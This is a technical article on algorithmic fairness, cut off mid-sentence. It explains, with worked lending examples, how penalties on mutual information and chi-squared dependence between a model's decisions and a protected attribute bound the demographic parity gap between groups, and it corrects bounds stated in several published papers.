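# When penalising dependence on a protected attribute bounds group-fairness gaps

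## Group-fairness gaps and measures of dependence

Group fairness requires automated decisions to treat groups of people alike in some measurable respect. The groups might be men and women, or applicants of different races, and the variable that defines them is the protected attribute, A. One common way to pursue group fairness in machine learning is to add a penalty, or regulariser, to the usual training loss, which measures prediction error. The penalty grows with the statistical dependence between the model's output and A, and its weight, λ, controls the trade-off between accuracy and lower dependence.

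Suppose a lender trains a model to make a decision Ŷ on each applicant, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. The training penalises I(Ŷ;A), the mutual information between decision and group, which is zero when the two are independent and grows as they depart from independence. After training, the mutual information is 0.02, and an auditor asks how far apart two groups' approval rates can still be. If the groups are equally large and the lender approves half of all applicants, approving 60% of one group and 40% of the other gives a value of 0.02. Whether that value rules out a larger gap depends on the sizes of the groups, which output the penalty covers, and the data used to calculate it.

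### The three gaps

Let q_a = P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) be the approval rate in group a. The demographic parity gap is the largest difference between two groups in this rate:

Δ_DP = max over groups a, b of |q_a − q_b|

For the lender above, the gap is 0.20. Demographic parity holds when this gap is zero. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also use lending to explain this standard, which they criticise. A lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay. The lender approves exactly those 50 in the first group and 50 applicants chosen at random in the second. Both approval rates are 50%, so the gap is zero, yet an applicant who would repay is certain to get a loan in the first group and has only a 50% chance in the second.

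Two further gaps catch this by bringing in the true label Y, with Y = 1 for someone who would repay. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among people whose true label is positive, that is, the difference in true-positive rates:

Δ_EOpp = max over a, b of |P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, Y=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=b, Y=1)|

The equalised odds gap also covers people who would default. It is the larger of the between-group differences in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. In the careless lender example, both differences are 0.5, so the equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps are both 0.5, while the demographic parity gap is zero.

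The demographic parity gap can also be nonzero when the other two gaps are zero. If 70% of one group and 50% of another would repay, a perfectly accurate model has no equal opportunity or equalised odds gap, but its demographic parity gap is 0.20. In general, therefore, bounding the demographic parity gap does not bound the other two, or vice versa.

Papers measure equalised-odds gaps differently, so readers need to check which definition a published figure uses. *FairBalance* (2021), a paper on data pre-processing, reports the average of the signed differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. Differences of +0.1 and −0.1 therefore average to zero, whereas the definition above gives 0.1.

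### Four measures

In each group the decision has a distribution: approve with probability q_a, refuse with probability 1 − q_a. Measures of dependence build on measures of how far apart such distributions lie. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose the approval rate is 60% under P and 50% under Q. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, which is about 0.0201. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q here gives about 0.0204. It is infinite when an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q.

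Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference:

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. For the same pair it is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. When the decision is yes or no, the total variation distance between two groups' decisions equals the difference in their approval rates, which is the demographic parity gap. Inequalities about total variation therefore apply directly to this gap.

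Mutual information averages the divergence of each group's distribution from the overall one, weighting each group by its share p_a of the population:

I(Ŷ;A) = Σ_a p_a D( P(Ŷ | A=a) ‖ P(Ŷ) )

The lender's two groups, at 60% and 40%, each diverge from the overall 50% by 0.0201 nats, so the average is 0.0201 as well.

Chi-squared dependence compares the joint distribution of decision and group with the product of their separate distributions, which is what the joint distribution would be under independence:

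χ²(Ŷ;A) = Σ over ŷ, a of P(ŷ,a)² / ( P(ŷ) p_a ) − 1

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) use this quantity as their penalty in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* and call it exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI). The lender's applicants fall into four cells (approved or refused, first or second group), with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. If decision and group were independent, each share would be 0.25. The squares of the actual shares sum to 0.26, so the ERMI is 0.26/0.25 − 1 = 0.04.

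### Pinsker's inequality and the data-processing inequality

The penalties use divergences and the gaps are differences in probability, so any guarantee needs a way across. Pinsker's inequality is the standard one. In words, two distributions with a small Kullback-Leibler divergence cannot be far apart in total variation:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 )

For the pair at 60% and 50%, the right-hand side is 0.1003 and the true distance is 0.1, so the bound is almost tight. The constant cannot be improved, and *On f-Divergences* (2018) concludes that, for distributions close together, the smallest possible divergence grows with the square of the distance. Because the bound scales with the square root of the divergence, reducing the bound by a factor of ten requires reducing the divergence by a factor of a hundred. Total variation never exceeds 1, so Pinsker's bound allows any distance once the divergence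 reaches 2 nats, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes.

The data-processing inequality covers what happens to an output after the model has produced it. Many lenders' models return a score R, a probability of repayment, and the lender turns it into a decision with a cut-off. If the decision depends on the score alone, perhaps with some independent randomness, then

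I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(R;A)

No operation on a variable can increase its mutual information with the protected attribute. Suppose a lender sorts applicants from two equally large groups into low, medium and high score bands. The shares in these bands are 20%, 40% and 40% in the first group and 40%, 20% and 40% in the second. The mutual information between score and group is about 0.034 nats. If the lender approves the top two bands, the approval rates are 80% and 60%, and the mutual information between decision and group is 0.024 nats. If it approves only the top band, both approval rates are 40% and the mutual information between decision and group is zero.

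The inequality applies only when decisions depend on the score alone. If a lender sets a separate cut-off for each group, its decisions also depend on A, and the inequality no longer applies. Hardt and colleagues deliberately choose group-specific cut-offs to equalise a finished model's error rates across groups. A careless or hostile user could also choose cut-offs that create a gap from a score that had none.

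### Where the penalties came from

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not remove dependence on it, because other features carry the same information. A postal address, for example, can indicate race. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, describe an earlier analysis of census records in which 30% of the men and 11% of the women had a high income, a difference of 19 percentage points. The difference grew to 34 points in the predictions of a simple classifier trained on the records, and it was still 28 points when the classifier was trained without the sex column.

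Their remedy, the prejudice remover, which they first presented in 2011, penalises the dependence directly. They define a "prejudice index" as the mutual information between the predicted class and the protected attribute, using natural logarithms. They add this index to the loss of a logistic regression with a weight η, the counterpart of λ. To compute the index, they average the model's predicted probabilities within each group and over everyone, and put the averages into the formula. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, still includes the method, with η set to 1 by default.

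Researchers later penalised other measures of dependence besides mutual information. A survey by Lowy and colleagues lists Pearson correlation, Rényi correlation (the largest correlation obtainable by transforming each of the two variables), several kernel-based measures and chi-squared dependence. *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) extends the mutual-information penalty to several protected attributes at once, so that it covers groups such as women of one race as well as women in general. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2020) applies the penalty to the representation rather than the decision. The representation is the encoding of a person's data from which later models make their predictions. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) generalises the prejudice remover to a family of penalties, one for each common fairness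 criterion.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* that existing penalties rest on such different distance measures that their behaviour is hard to reason about and their performance is inconsistent across tasks. Monnier and colleagues warn that even values of a single measure, raw mutual information, are not in general comparable across fairness criteria.

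### Zero and nearly zero

If a dependence penalty is zero, the fairness gap is also zero, provided the penalty matches the gap. Mutual information and chi-squared dependence are zero exactly when decision and group are independent, and the total variation distance between every pair of groups is then zero too. Kang and colleagues state as a lemma that demographic parity holds if and only if I(Ŷ;A) = 0. Equal opportunity corresponds to zero mutual information among people with Y = 1. Equalised odds corresponds to zero conditional mutual information, I(Ŷ;A|Y), which is mutual information computed within each true-label class and averaged over the classes. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses this quantity to measure how far a model violates equalised odds.

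Trained models rarely reach zero, however, and the scales differ above zero. The following values are for two groups of equal size and an overall approval rate of one half.

| Approval rates | Demographic parity gap | Mutual information (nats) | Chi-squared dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
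| 55% and 45% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A mutual information of 0.020 is about 3% of the largest value possible in this setting, while the corresponding gap is 20% of the largest possible gap. Normalising does not help much, since Kamishima and colleagues' index, which is scaled from 0 to 1, is only 0.03 for the lender. The census records show the same pattern. Women make up a third of the file, and a 19-percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women with high incomes corresponds to a mutual information of only 0.024 nats between sex and income class.

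Published results fall in this range. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues built representations of census records meant to hide a person's sex, and estimated the remaining information about sex at 0.01 to 0.08, against 0.28 to 0.63 for two earlier methods. This is a large improvement, but the low estimates alone don't rule out differences in treatment that most people would call substantial.

### The links a guarantee needs

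A guarantee that uses the figure in a training log to bound the largest difference between two groups depends on five steps, each of which can fail even if the others hold.

1. The penalty attained. The weight λ puts a price on dependence and sets no ceiling, so only the value after training counts, whatever λ was. Reading that value takes some care. Kamishima and colleagues drop the division by the number of records from their penalty, so on a file of 16,281 people, the size of the one they used, an index of 0.02 shows up as a penalty of about 326.

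2. The true dependence. The lender computes its penalty on a sample, often on the small batch of records in a single training step, and the guarantee concerns future applicants. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside on the ground that, with two groups and two labels, a handful of probabilities describes everything and is easy to estimate, so long as groups and labels are reasonably balanced. Often they are not, and *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) derives an error bound that loosens as either group in the sample shrinks. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, add that researchers frequently blur two tasks here: limiting what a trained model reveals about the protected attributes in its training sample, and carrying a demographic parity figure from that sample to the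 population. The latter needs a separate limit, on how much the model depends on the protected attributes and the features of the training records together.

3. The distribution of outputs. A dependence measure compresses the differences between all the groups' output distributions into one number. An inequality such as Pinsker's has to turn that number back into a distance between distributions, and its constant decides how much the guarantee is worth.

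4. The decisions. The penalty may cover a score or a representation, and the data-processing inequality then carries it to any decision that uses nothing else. Many penalties, the prejudice remover among them, work instead with predicted probabilities averaged over each group. Those averages describe a lender that approves each applicant by a random draw with the predicted probability. A lender that applies a cut-off makes different decisions, and the penalty on the averages does not cover them.

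5. Each group's gap. Mutual information and chi-squared dependence weight every group by its share of the population, while the gap is a maximum that takes no notice of shares. Very small groups are common once attributes are combined: in the collection of face photographs that Monnier and colleagues use, one subgroup of women has hundreds of times as many pictures as another. *FairSplit* (2026) makes the price explicit for a kernel-based dependence measure, with a bound on the demographic parity gap whose constant grows as the two smallest groups shrink.

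## How mutual information and chi-squared dependence bound the demographic parity gap

For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the mutual information I(Ŷ;A) bounds the demographic parity gap from above. Chi-squared dependence, together with the group shares and the overall approval rate, determines the gap exactly. Both derivations assume that dependence is measured on the lender's actual decisions and that the value used is the true value for the whole applicant population.

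### From mutual information to the gap

Let q be the overall approval rate, and write D(q_a‖q) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of group a's decisions from the overall ones. In this notation, mutual information is

I(Ŷ;A) = Σ_a p_a D(q_a‖q)

The total variation distance between the two distributions is |q_a − q|. Pinsker's inequality, squared and rearranged, therefore gives D(q_a‖q) ≥ 2(q_a − q)² for every group. Substituting this into the average gives

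Σ_a p_a (q_a − q)² ≤ I/2

The left-hand side is the variance of the approval rates across groups, with each group weighted by its share. So far the number of groups does not matter. With two groups, of shares π and 1 − π, the variance depends only on the shares and the gap Δ. The overall rate q is the weighted average of the two groups' rates, so the first group's rate lies (1 − π)Δ away from q and the second group's lies πΔ away. The variance is then

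π(1−π)²Δ² + (1−π)π²Δ² = π(1−π)Δ²

and the bound follows:

Δ ≤ √( I / (2π(1−π)) )

The lender in the auditor's question has a mutual information of 0.02. If the two groups are equally large, π(1−π) is 0.25 and the gap cannot exceed √0.04 = 0.20. Approval rates of 60% and 40% are therefore close to the worst case. If the groups make up 70% and 30% of applicants, the limit is 0.22, and it keeps rising as the smaller group's share shrinks.

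The inequality also gives the lender a training target, since keeping I ≤ 2π(1−π)Δ² guarantees a gap of at most Δ. With group shares of 70% and 30%, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points this way requires a mutual information of at most about 0.001 nats, and guaranteeing at most 1 point requires about 0.00004. The bound is uninformative once I reaches 2π(1−π), because the ceiling on the gap is then 1 or more. For equal groups this happens at 0.5 nats, below the maximum possible mutual information of 0.69.

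In the census records, the mutual information between sex and income class is 0.024 nats. The bound therefore allows a gap of at most about 23 percentage points between the sexes, and the actual gap is 19.

### A worked example with shares of 70% and 30%

Suppose 70% of applicants belong to one group and 30% to another, and the lender approves 50% of the first group and 40% of the second. The demographic parity gap is 0.10, and the overall approval rate is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.47.

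The larger group's divergence from the overall rate is 0.5 ln(0.50/0.47) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.53), about 0.0018 nats. The smaller group lies further from the overall rate, and its divergence is about 0.0099. Weighting by the shares gives

I = 0.7 × 0.0018 + 0.3 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.00424

The bound on the gap is √(0.00424/0.42) ≈ 0.1005, and the true gap is 0.10. Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight here because the overall approval rate is close to one half.

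### Chi-squared dependence as an exact identity

Chi-squared dependence also averages a divergence over the groups. Dividing each joint probability by the group's share turns its definition into

χ²(Ŷ;A) = Σ_a p_a Σ_ŷ ( P(ŷ | A=a) − P(ŷ) )² / P(ŷ)

A binary decision has two outcomes, and the approval and refusal rates of group a differ from the overall ones by the same amount, q_a − q, with opposite signs. The inner sum is therefore (q_a − q)² × (1/q + 1/(1−q)), and the bracket simplifies to 1/(q(1−q)). Hence

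χ² = Σ_a p_a (q_a − q)² / ( q(1−q) )

The numerator is the same variance of approval rates as before. For two groups it equals π(1−π)Δ², and solving for the gap gives

Δ = √( q(1−q) χ² / (π(1−π)) )

Every step of the derivation is an equality, so the formula gives the gap exactly. In the 70/30 example, χ² is 0.21 × 0.01 / 0.2491, or about 0.0084, and substituting it into the formula gives a gap of 0.10.

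The identity can also be written in terms of correlation. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a binary decision and two groups, the gap equals |Cov(Ŷ,A)| / Var(A). In the example, the covariance is 0.021 and the variance of A is 0.21, which again gives 0.10. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, about 0.092. Its square, 0.0084, equals the chi-squared dependence, as it does for any two binary variables.

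A lender who can compute χ² from its own decisions can also compute the gap directly by subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's. The formula is useful to someone who has only the penalty's value, for example from a training log, or who wants to choose a target before training starts. That person may not know the approval rate q, but q(1−q) is never more than 1/4, so the gap is at most √(χ²/(4π(1−π))). In the example, this bound is 0.1002.

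### How the two measures are ordered

Mutual information never exceeds chi-squared dependence. The proof looks at the ratio of the joint probability P(ŷ,a) to the product P(ŷ)p_a. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with the average taken over the joint distribution. The average of the ratio itself, over the same distribution, is 1 + χ². The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

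I ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ²

The last step holds because ln(1 + x) never exceeds x. In the 70/30 example, the three quantities are 0.00424, 0.00839 and 0.00843.

Lowy and colleagues prove the same ordering in Lemma 1 (Appendix C) of their paper, using a family of measures called Rényi mutual information. Each measure has a parameter called its order, and the measures grow as the order increases. Ordinary mutual information has order 1. The measure of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), which is why χ² itself is called "exponential Rényi mutual information". They present the lemma as a minor change to known results.

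A small χ² therefore guarantees a small I. Substituting χ² for I in the mutual information bound gives a valid but looser bound. In the example, this bound is 0.14, while using χ² directly gives 0.1002. The substitution loosens the bound because I is about half of χ² when the groups' approval rates are close together, since D(q_a‖q) is then approximately (q_a − q)²/(2q(1−q)).

The converse needs a condition. Dividing the earlier inequality for the variance by q(1−q) gives, for a binary decision and any number of groups,

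χ² ≤ I / (2q(1−q))

A small I thus guarantees a small χ² as long as the overall approval rate q is not close to 0 or 1. The bound is χ² ≤ 2I at q = 0.5, but the multiplier rises to 5.6 at q = 0.1 and about 50 at q = 0.01. If the decision has more than two outcomes, χ² is at most I divided by the probability of the rarest outcome.

Part of this weakening is real, and part comes from Pinsker's inequality, which uses the same constant for every q. The following cases separate the two.

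| Group shares | Approval rates | True gap | I (nats) | Ceiling on the gap from I | χ² | χ²/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.0201 | 0.201 | 0.0400 | 1.99 |
| 70% and 30% | 50% and 40% | 0.10 | 0.0042 | 0.1005 | 0.0084 | 1.99 |
| 50% and 50% | 3% and 1% | 0.02 | 0.0027 | 0.073 | 0.0051 | 1.91 |
| 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.693 | none (above 1) | 1.00 | 1.44 |
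| 1% and 99% | 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.056 | none (above 1) | 1.00 | 17.9 |

In the third row, the lender approves only 2% of applicants overall. The converse allows χ² to be 25 times I, but the actual ratio is 1.9, so nearly all of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality. The measures diverge substantially in the last row, where the lender approves everyone in a tiny group and nobody else. Decision and group are perfectly dependent, so chi-squared dependence takes its maximum value of 1, but mutual information is only 0.056 nats because there is so little uncertainty about either variable.

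In the third row, the mutual information bound allows a gap of 7.3 percentage points when the true gap is 2. For small gaps, the bound is too large by a factor of about 1/(2√(q(1−q))), which is 1.002 at the worked example's 47% approval rate and 3.6 at a 2% rate. A lender that approves a moderate share of applicants can use the mutual information bound without adjustment. For decisions that favour very few people, such as admission to a selective programme, χ² together with q gives a much more accurate figure.

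For two groups, the choice between the measures as a training penalty may make little difference. Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, trained models on census records with six divergences as penalties, including mutual information and χ², and found no significant variation between the results when sex was the only protected attribute. The reason may be that, once q and π are fixed, the gap alone determines the joint distribution of a binary decision and two groups, except for which group has the higher rate of positive decisions. Each penalty therefore measures the same quantity on a different scale.

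### What the FERMI lemmas say about the gap

Lowy and colleagues call their training method FERMI, and they argue for it partly on the ground that ERMI, their name for χ², bounds the other fairness violations in common use. Their Lemma 3 is the one that concerns demographic parity. It states that

L_q(Ŷ,A) ≤ √χ²

Here L_q is the q-norm of the differences |P(ŷ,a) − P(ŷ)p_a| over all pairs of a decision and a group. The subscript q is unrelated to the approval rate. L_∞ is the largest difference, and L_1 is the sum of the differences. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to bound L_1, the largest of these norms.

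The lemma is correct, but L_∞ is a different quantity from the gap between approval rates. In the 70/30 example, approved members of the larger group make up 35% of all applicants. Under independence they would make up 0.47 × 0.7 = 32.9%, a difference of 0.021, and the other three cells differ by the same amount. In general, for two groups and a binary decision, each cell differs from independence by π(1−π)Δ. L_∞ is therefore the gap weighted by the group shares, and Lowy and colleagues note that it matches an earlier definition of demographic parity violation. The lemma correctly bounds 0.021 by √0.0084 = 0.092, but the demographic parity gap is 0.10, which exceeds that bound.

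For two groups, the exact identity implies that √χ² bounds the gap (Δ ≤ √χ²) if and only if q(1−q) ≤ π(1−π). This condition always holds when the groups are the same size. It fails when the split between approvals and refusals is more even than the split between the groups, as in the example, where approvals and refusals split 47 to 53 and the groups split 70 to 30.

Lemma 3 can still yield a valid bound on the gap if the group shares are kept. The four cells together give L_1 = 4π(1−π)Δ, so Δ ≤ √χ²/(4π(1−π)), or 0.109 in the example. In their Lemma 8, Lowy and colleagues instead bound the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate by √χ² divided by the smallest group's share. In the example that gives 0.31, while the smaller group's actual distance is 0.07. They acknowledge that the bounds in Lemmas 1 to 3 are not tight in general, but say this is of no practical concern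 because a small ERMI still guarantees small violations of the other kinds. That is a fair defence of ERMI as a training penalty, but not as an audit measure, because an auditor needs to know how small the violations are.

Later papers have dropped the qualifications. Baharlouei and colleagues use "demographic parity violation" to mean the demographic parity gap itself, and their Proposition C.3 states that χ² is an upper bound on it, citing Lemma 3 as the proof. Read literally, this means Δ ≤ χ², without the square root or the shares. The lender with approval rates of 60% and 40% is a counterexample, with a gap of 0.20 and a χ² of 0.04. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which adapts the method to data that change between training and use, also cites Lemma 3 for the statement that ERMI is an upper bound on the demographic parity violation. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (2022) repeats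 the general claim that ERMI bounds mutual information, Rényi correlation and the L_q violation. None of this undermines the training methods, which need only a penalty that is zero at independence and grows away from it. But a reader who takes a reported χ² of 0.04 to mean that the gap is at most 4 percentage points could be wrong by a factor of five.

### The missing square in Lemma 2

The Rényi correlation, ρ, is the largest correlation obtainable by transforming each of the two variables. Lemma 2 in the same appendix, as printed, gives ρ ≤ χ², with equality when there are two groups.

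The 70/30 example contradicts this. When a variable has only two values, any transformation of it merely shifts and rescales it, which leaves the size of a correlation unchanged. For a binary decision and two groups, ρ is therefore the ordinary correlation in absolute value. That is 0.092, eleven times the χ² of 0.0084. The correct relation has the correlation squared:

ρ² ≤ χ²

with equality when there are two groups or the decision is binary. In the example both sides are 0.0084.

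The slip seems to come from Lemma 5 of the appendix, which the proof of Lemma 2 uses. Lemma 5 concerns a matrix whose eigenvalues describe the dependence between decision and group. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and the lemma correctly states that the others add up to χ². It then sets the second-largest eigenvalue equal to the Rényi correlation ρ, when it should be ρ². The matrix is the product of a normalised table of joint probabilities and its transpose, so its eigenvalues are the squares of the table's singular values, and ρ is the second-largest of those singular values.

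The Rényi correlation lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the correlation, and the printed lemma overstates what a small χ² guarantees. Under the printed lemma, a χ² of 0.01 would keep the Rényi correlation at or below 0.01, but it can be as high as 0.1. Proposition C.4 of Baharlouei and colleagues repeats the error by citing Lemma 2 for the claim that χ² bounds the Rényi correlation.

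Lowy and colleagues compare FERMI with two earlier methods, including the one in *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019). They write that all three have the same objective in the binary case, because ERMI and the Rényi correlation are then equal. This is right for a method that penalises ρ², which equals ERMI in that case. A penalty on ρ itself would push much harder against small dependence, since halving the gap (at a fixed approval rate) halves ρ but cuts ρ² to a quarter.

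The corrected relation explains why, in the experiments of *Rényi Fair Inference*, minimising the Rényi correlation eventually minimised a normalised mutual information as well. For a binary decision, χ² equals ρ², so I ≤ ln(1 + ρ²), and driving ρ to zero also drives I to zero. The corrected relation also supports a method in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) that trains a neural network to estimate χ² and minimise it as an upper bound.

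### Other bounds based on Pinsker's inequality

Several papers derive a fairness bound from mutual information and Pinsker's inequality, and their constants differ because they apply the inequality at different points.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, study models that several parties, such as banks, train together without pooling their data. They measure unfairness across all the parties by I(Ŷ;A) and justify the choice with a lemma for two groups:

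Δ ≤ √(I/2) / (2π(1−π))

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality once, to the joint distribution of decision and group against the product of their marginal distributions. The total variation distance between these is 2π(1−π)Δ, and the lemma follows. One line of the proof equates the gap between the groups with the smaller distance between one group's rate and the overall rate, but the result still holds. A corollary applies the same formula to each party, using that party's own group shares.

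For equal groups, this bound equals the one derived above. For unequal groups, it is larger by a factor of 1/(2√(π(1−π))). In the 70/30 example it is 0.110, compared with 0.1005 from the group-by-group argument, and with shares of 95% and 5% it is 2.3 times as large. The total variation distance averages the absolute distances of the groups' rates from the overall rate, while the group-by-group argument averages their squares. A small group far from the overall rate adds more to an average of squares, so the group-by-group argument gives a smaller bound for the same mutual information.

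Hamman and Dutta remark that their lemma is exactly as tight as Pinsker's inequality and becomes tighter as mutual information falls. But with unequal groups, the extra factor remains however small the mutual information becomes. They also give their numerical examples in bits, whereas Pinsker's inequality with the constant ½ is for nats. Inserting a value in bits leaves the bound valid but makes it about 20% larger.

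*InfoCensor* (Zheng and Li, 2022) penalises I(Ŷ;A) in a model that a client and a server run jointly. It computes I as if all groups were equally large, so that a rare group counts as much as a common one. Theorem 4.4 states that, for k groups, the absolute differences between any one group's decision probabilities and the overall probabilities sum to at most √(2kI). For two equal groups and a binary decision, this sum equals the demographic parity gap, so the theorem gives Δ ≤ 2√I. The proof keeps only one group's divergence and drops the others, which are never negative. Keeping both groups' divergences gives the tighter bound Δ ≤ √(2I). For the lender at 60% and 40%, the two bounds are 0.28 and 0.20.

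*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) starts from a given gap and group share and derives the smallest mutual information compatible with them, though for a representation of the data rather than a decision. Luo and colleagues found that upper bounds of this type are typically loose, clearly above the gap they measured. Their finding also concerns representations, where the mutual information covers everything a later model could use, so it does not carry over to a bound on the decision itself. In the 70/30 example, that bound was within 1% of the true gap.

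Sudjianto's *Theoretical Foundations of Algorithmic Fairness* presents Pinsker's inequality as a universal link between information measures and all the major definitions of fairness. The inequality does link them for demographic parity, but the three derivations compared here show that it does not by itself determine the constant in the bound. For the same mutual information, the upper bound on the demographic parity gap can differ between derivations by a factor of 1.4 when the groups are equal in size and by more than 2 when they are very unequal.

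### Mutual information as the definition of parity

Some researchers define approximate fairness by a limit on mutual information rather than on the demographic parity gap. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, call an output fair to within ε if its mutual information with the protected attribute is at most ε. They look for the output that contains the most information about the task, subject to this limit and a second limit on how much of the original data it retains. The 2026 paper *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* uses the same condition under the name "information parity".

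The reason to allow a positive ε is that exact parity can make an output useless. Suppose a lender knows only which of two districts an applicant lives in, and women make up 80% of applicants in one district and 40% in the other. Any output that depends on the district then carries some information about sex. To reach zero dependence, the lender must ignore the district, which is all it knows about the applicant. The 2025 paper proves a general version of this and shows that permitting a little dependence can make the output more useful.

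The definition of bounded parity, I ≤ ε, is consistent and convenient to optimise, but ε does not directly measure the difference in treatment between groups. For two equal groups, a limit of 0.05 nats allows approval rates of 65% and 35%, a gap of 30 percentage points. For a binary decision, the bound derived above shows that I ≤ ε implies a gap of at most √(ε/(2π(1−π))).

*On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) uses a stricter condition, which limits every value of the output separately instead of an average over them. For a lender's decision, it would compare the mix of groups among approved applicants with the mix among all applicants, and do the same for refused applicants. The chi-squared divergence must be at most ε² in both comparisons. Averaging the two gives χ² ≤ ε², so the exact identity applies, but the separate limits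 imply more:

Δ ≤ ε · min(q, 1−q) / √(π(1−π))

The difference between the average and pointwise limits matters when approvals are rare. With groups of equal size, an approval rate of 2% and ε = 0.1, the average limit allows a gap of 2.8 percentage points, while the pointwise limit allows 0.4. The average limit allows a very uneven mix of groups among the few approved applicants if the mix among the many refused is almost even, which the pointwise limit does not.

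## Why a small group can have a large gap under a small penalty

Mutual information and chi-squared dependence weight each group by its share of the population, so both can stay close to zero even when a lender treats a small group very differently from everyone else. The factor π(1−π) in the earlier two-group bound accounts for this. With more groups, the bound on how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate depends on that group's share.

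### Bounds for any number of groups

To bound one group's distance from the overall approval rate, merge all the other groups into "everyone else", with share 1 − p_a. Merging is an operation on A, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the mutual information. The two-group bound then limits the difference between group a's rate and everyone else's to √(I/(2p_a(1−p_a))). The distance from q_a to the overall rate q is 1 − p_a times that difference, which gives

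|q_a − q| ≤ √( (1−p_a) I / (2p_a) )

For two particular groups a and b, the starting point is the earlier inequality Σ_a p_a (q_a − q)² ≤ I/2. No term in the sum is negative, so the terms for a and b alone also add up to at most I/2. The difference |q_a − q_b| is at most |q_a − q| + |q_b − q|. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most 1/p_a + 1/p_b times the two weighted terms, and hence

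|q_a − q_b| ≤ √( (1/p_a + 1/p_b) I / 2 )

With only two groups, 1/π + 1/(1−π) equals 1/(π(1−π)), so the formula reduces to the earlier one. With more than two groups, the sizes of the two smallest determine the upper bound on the demographic parity gap. If all K groups are the same size, the bound is √(KI).

Both arguments also work for chi-squared dependence, with q(1−q)χ² in place of I/2.

### A group of 1%

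Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a small group, and the lender approves 10% of them and 50% of everyone else. The gap is 0.40, and the overall approval rate is 49.6%.

The small group's decisions diverge from the overall ones by 0.36 nats, which is a very large divergence. Multiplied by a share of 0.01, it adds only 0.0036 to the mutual information. Everyone else is so close to the overall rate that the other 99% of applicants add about 0.00003. The mutual information is therefore about 0.0036 nats, and the bound on the gap is

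√( 0.0036 / (2 × 0.01 × 0.99) ) ≈ 0.43

So the bound is fairly close to the actual gap. But calculating the bound requires the small group's share, which a training log may not record. If the same 0.0036 nats came from two equal groups, the gap could be at most 0.085, a fifth as large.

Chi-squared dependence is similarly small here, at 0.0063. The general bound that Lowy and colleagues prove, √χ² divided by the smallest group's share, is about 8, which is too large to rule out any gap. Their bound is much too loose for rare groups because it divides by the share itself rather than by its square root.

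The penalty also has an upper limit, however badly the lender behaves. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the protected attribute, H(A) = −Σ_a p_a ln p_a, which measures the uncertainty about a random applicant's group. With shares of 1% and 99%, H(A) is 0.056 nats. If the lender rejects the whole small group and approves half of everyone else, the mutual information is only 0.0069 nats. It reaches 0.056 only if the decision reveals every applicant's group.

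The auditor's mutual information value of 0.02 nats limits the gap to 20 percentage points when the groups are of equal size. Here, the lender could reject every member of the small group and approve 87% of the rest without exceeding that value. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points, the lender would have to reduce the mutual information to 0.00005 nats, compared with 0.00125 for equal groups.

### Two quantities called "L∞ violation"

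Some definitions of fairness build the discount for small groups into the violation itself. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call a model γ-fair in the sense of statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) if every group satisfies

p_a |q_a − q| ≤ γ

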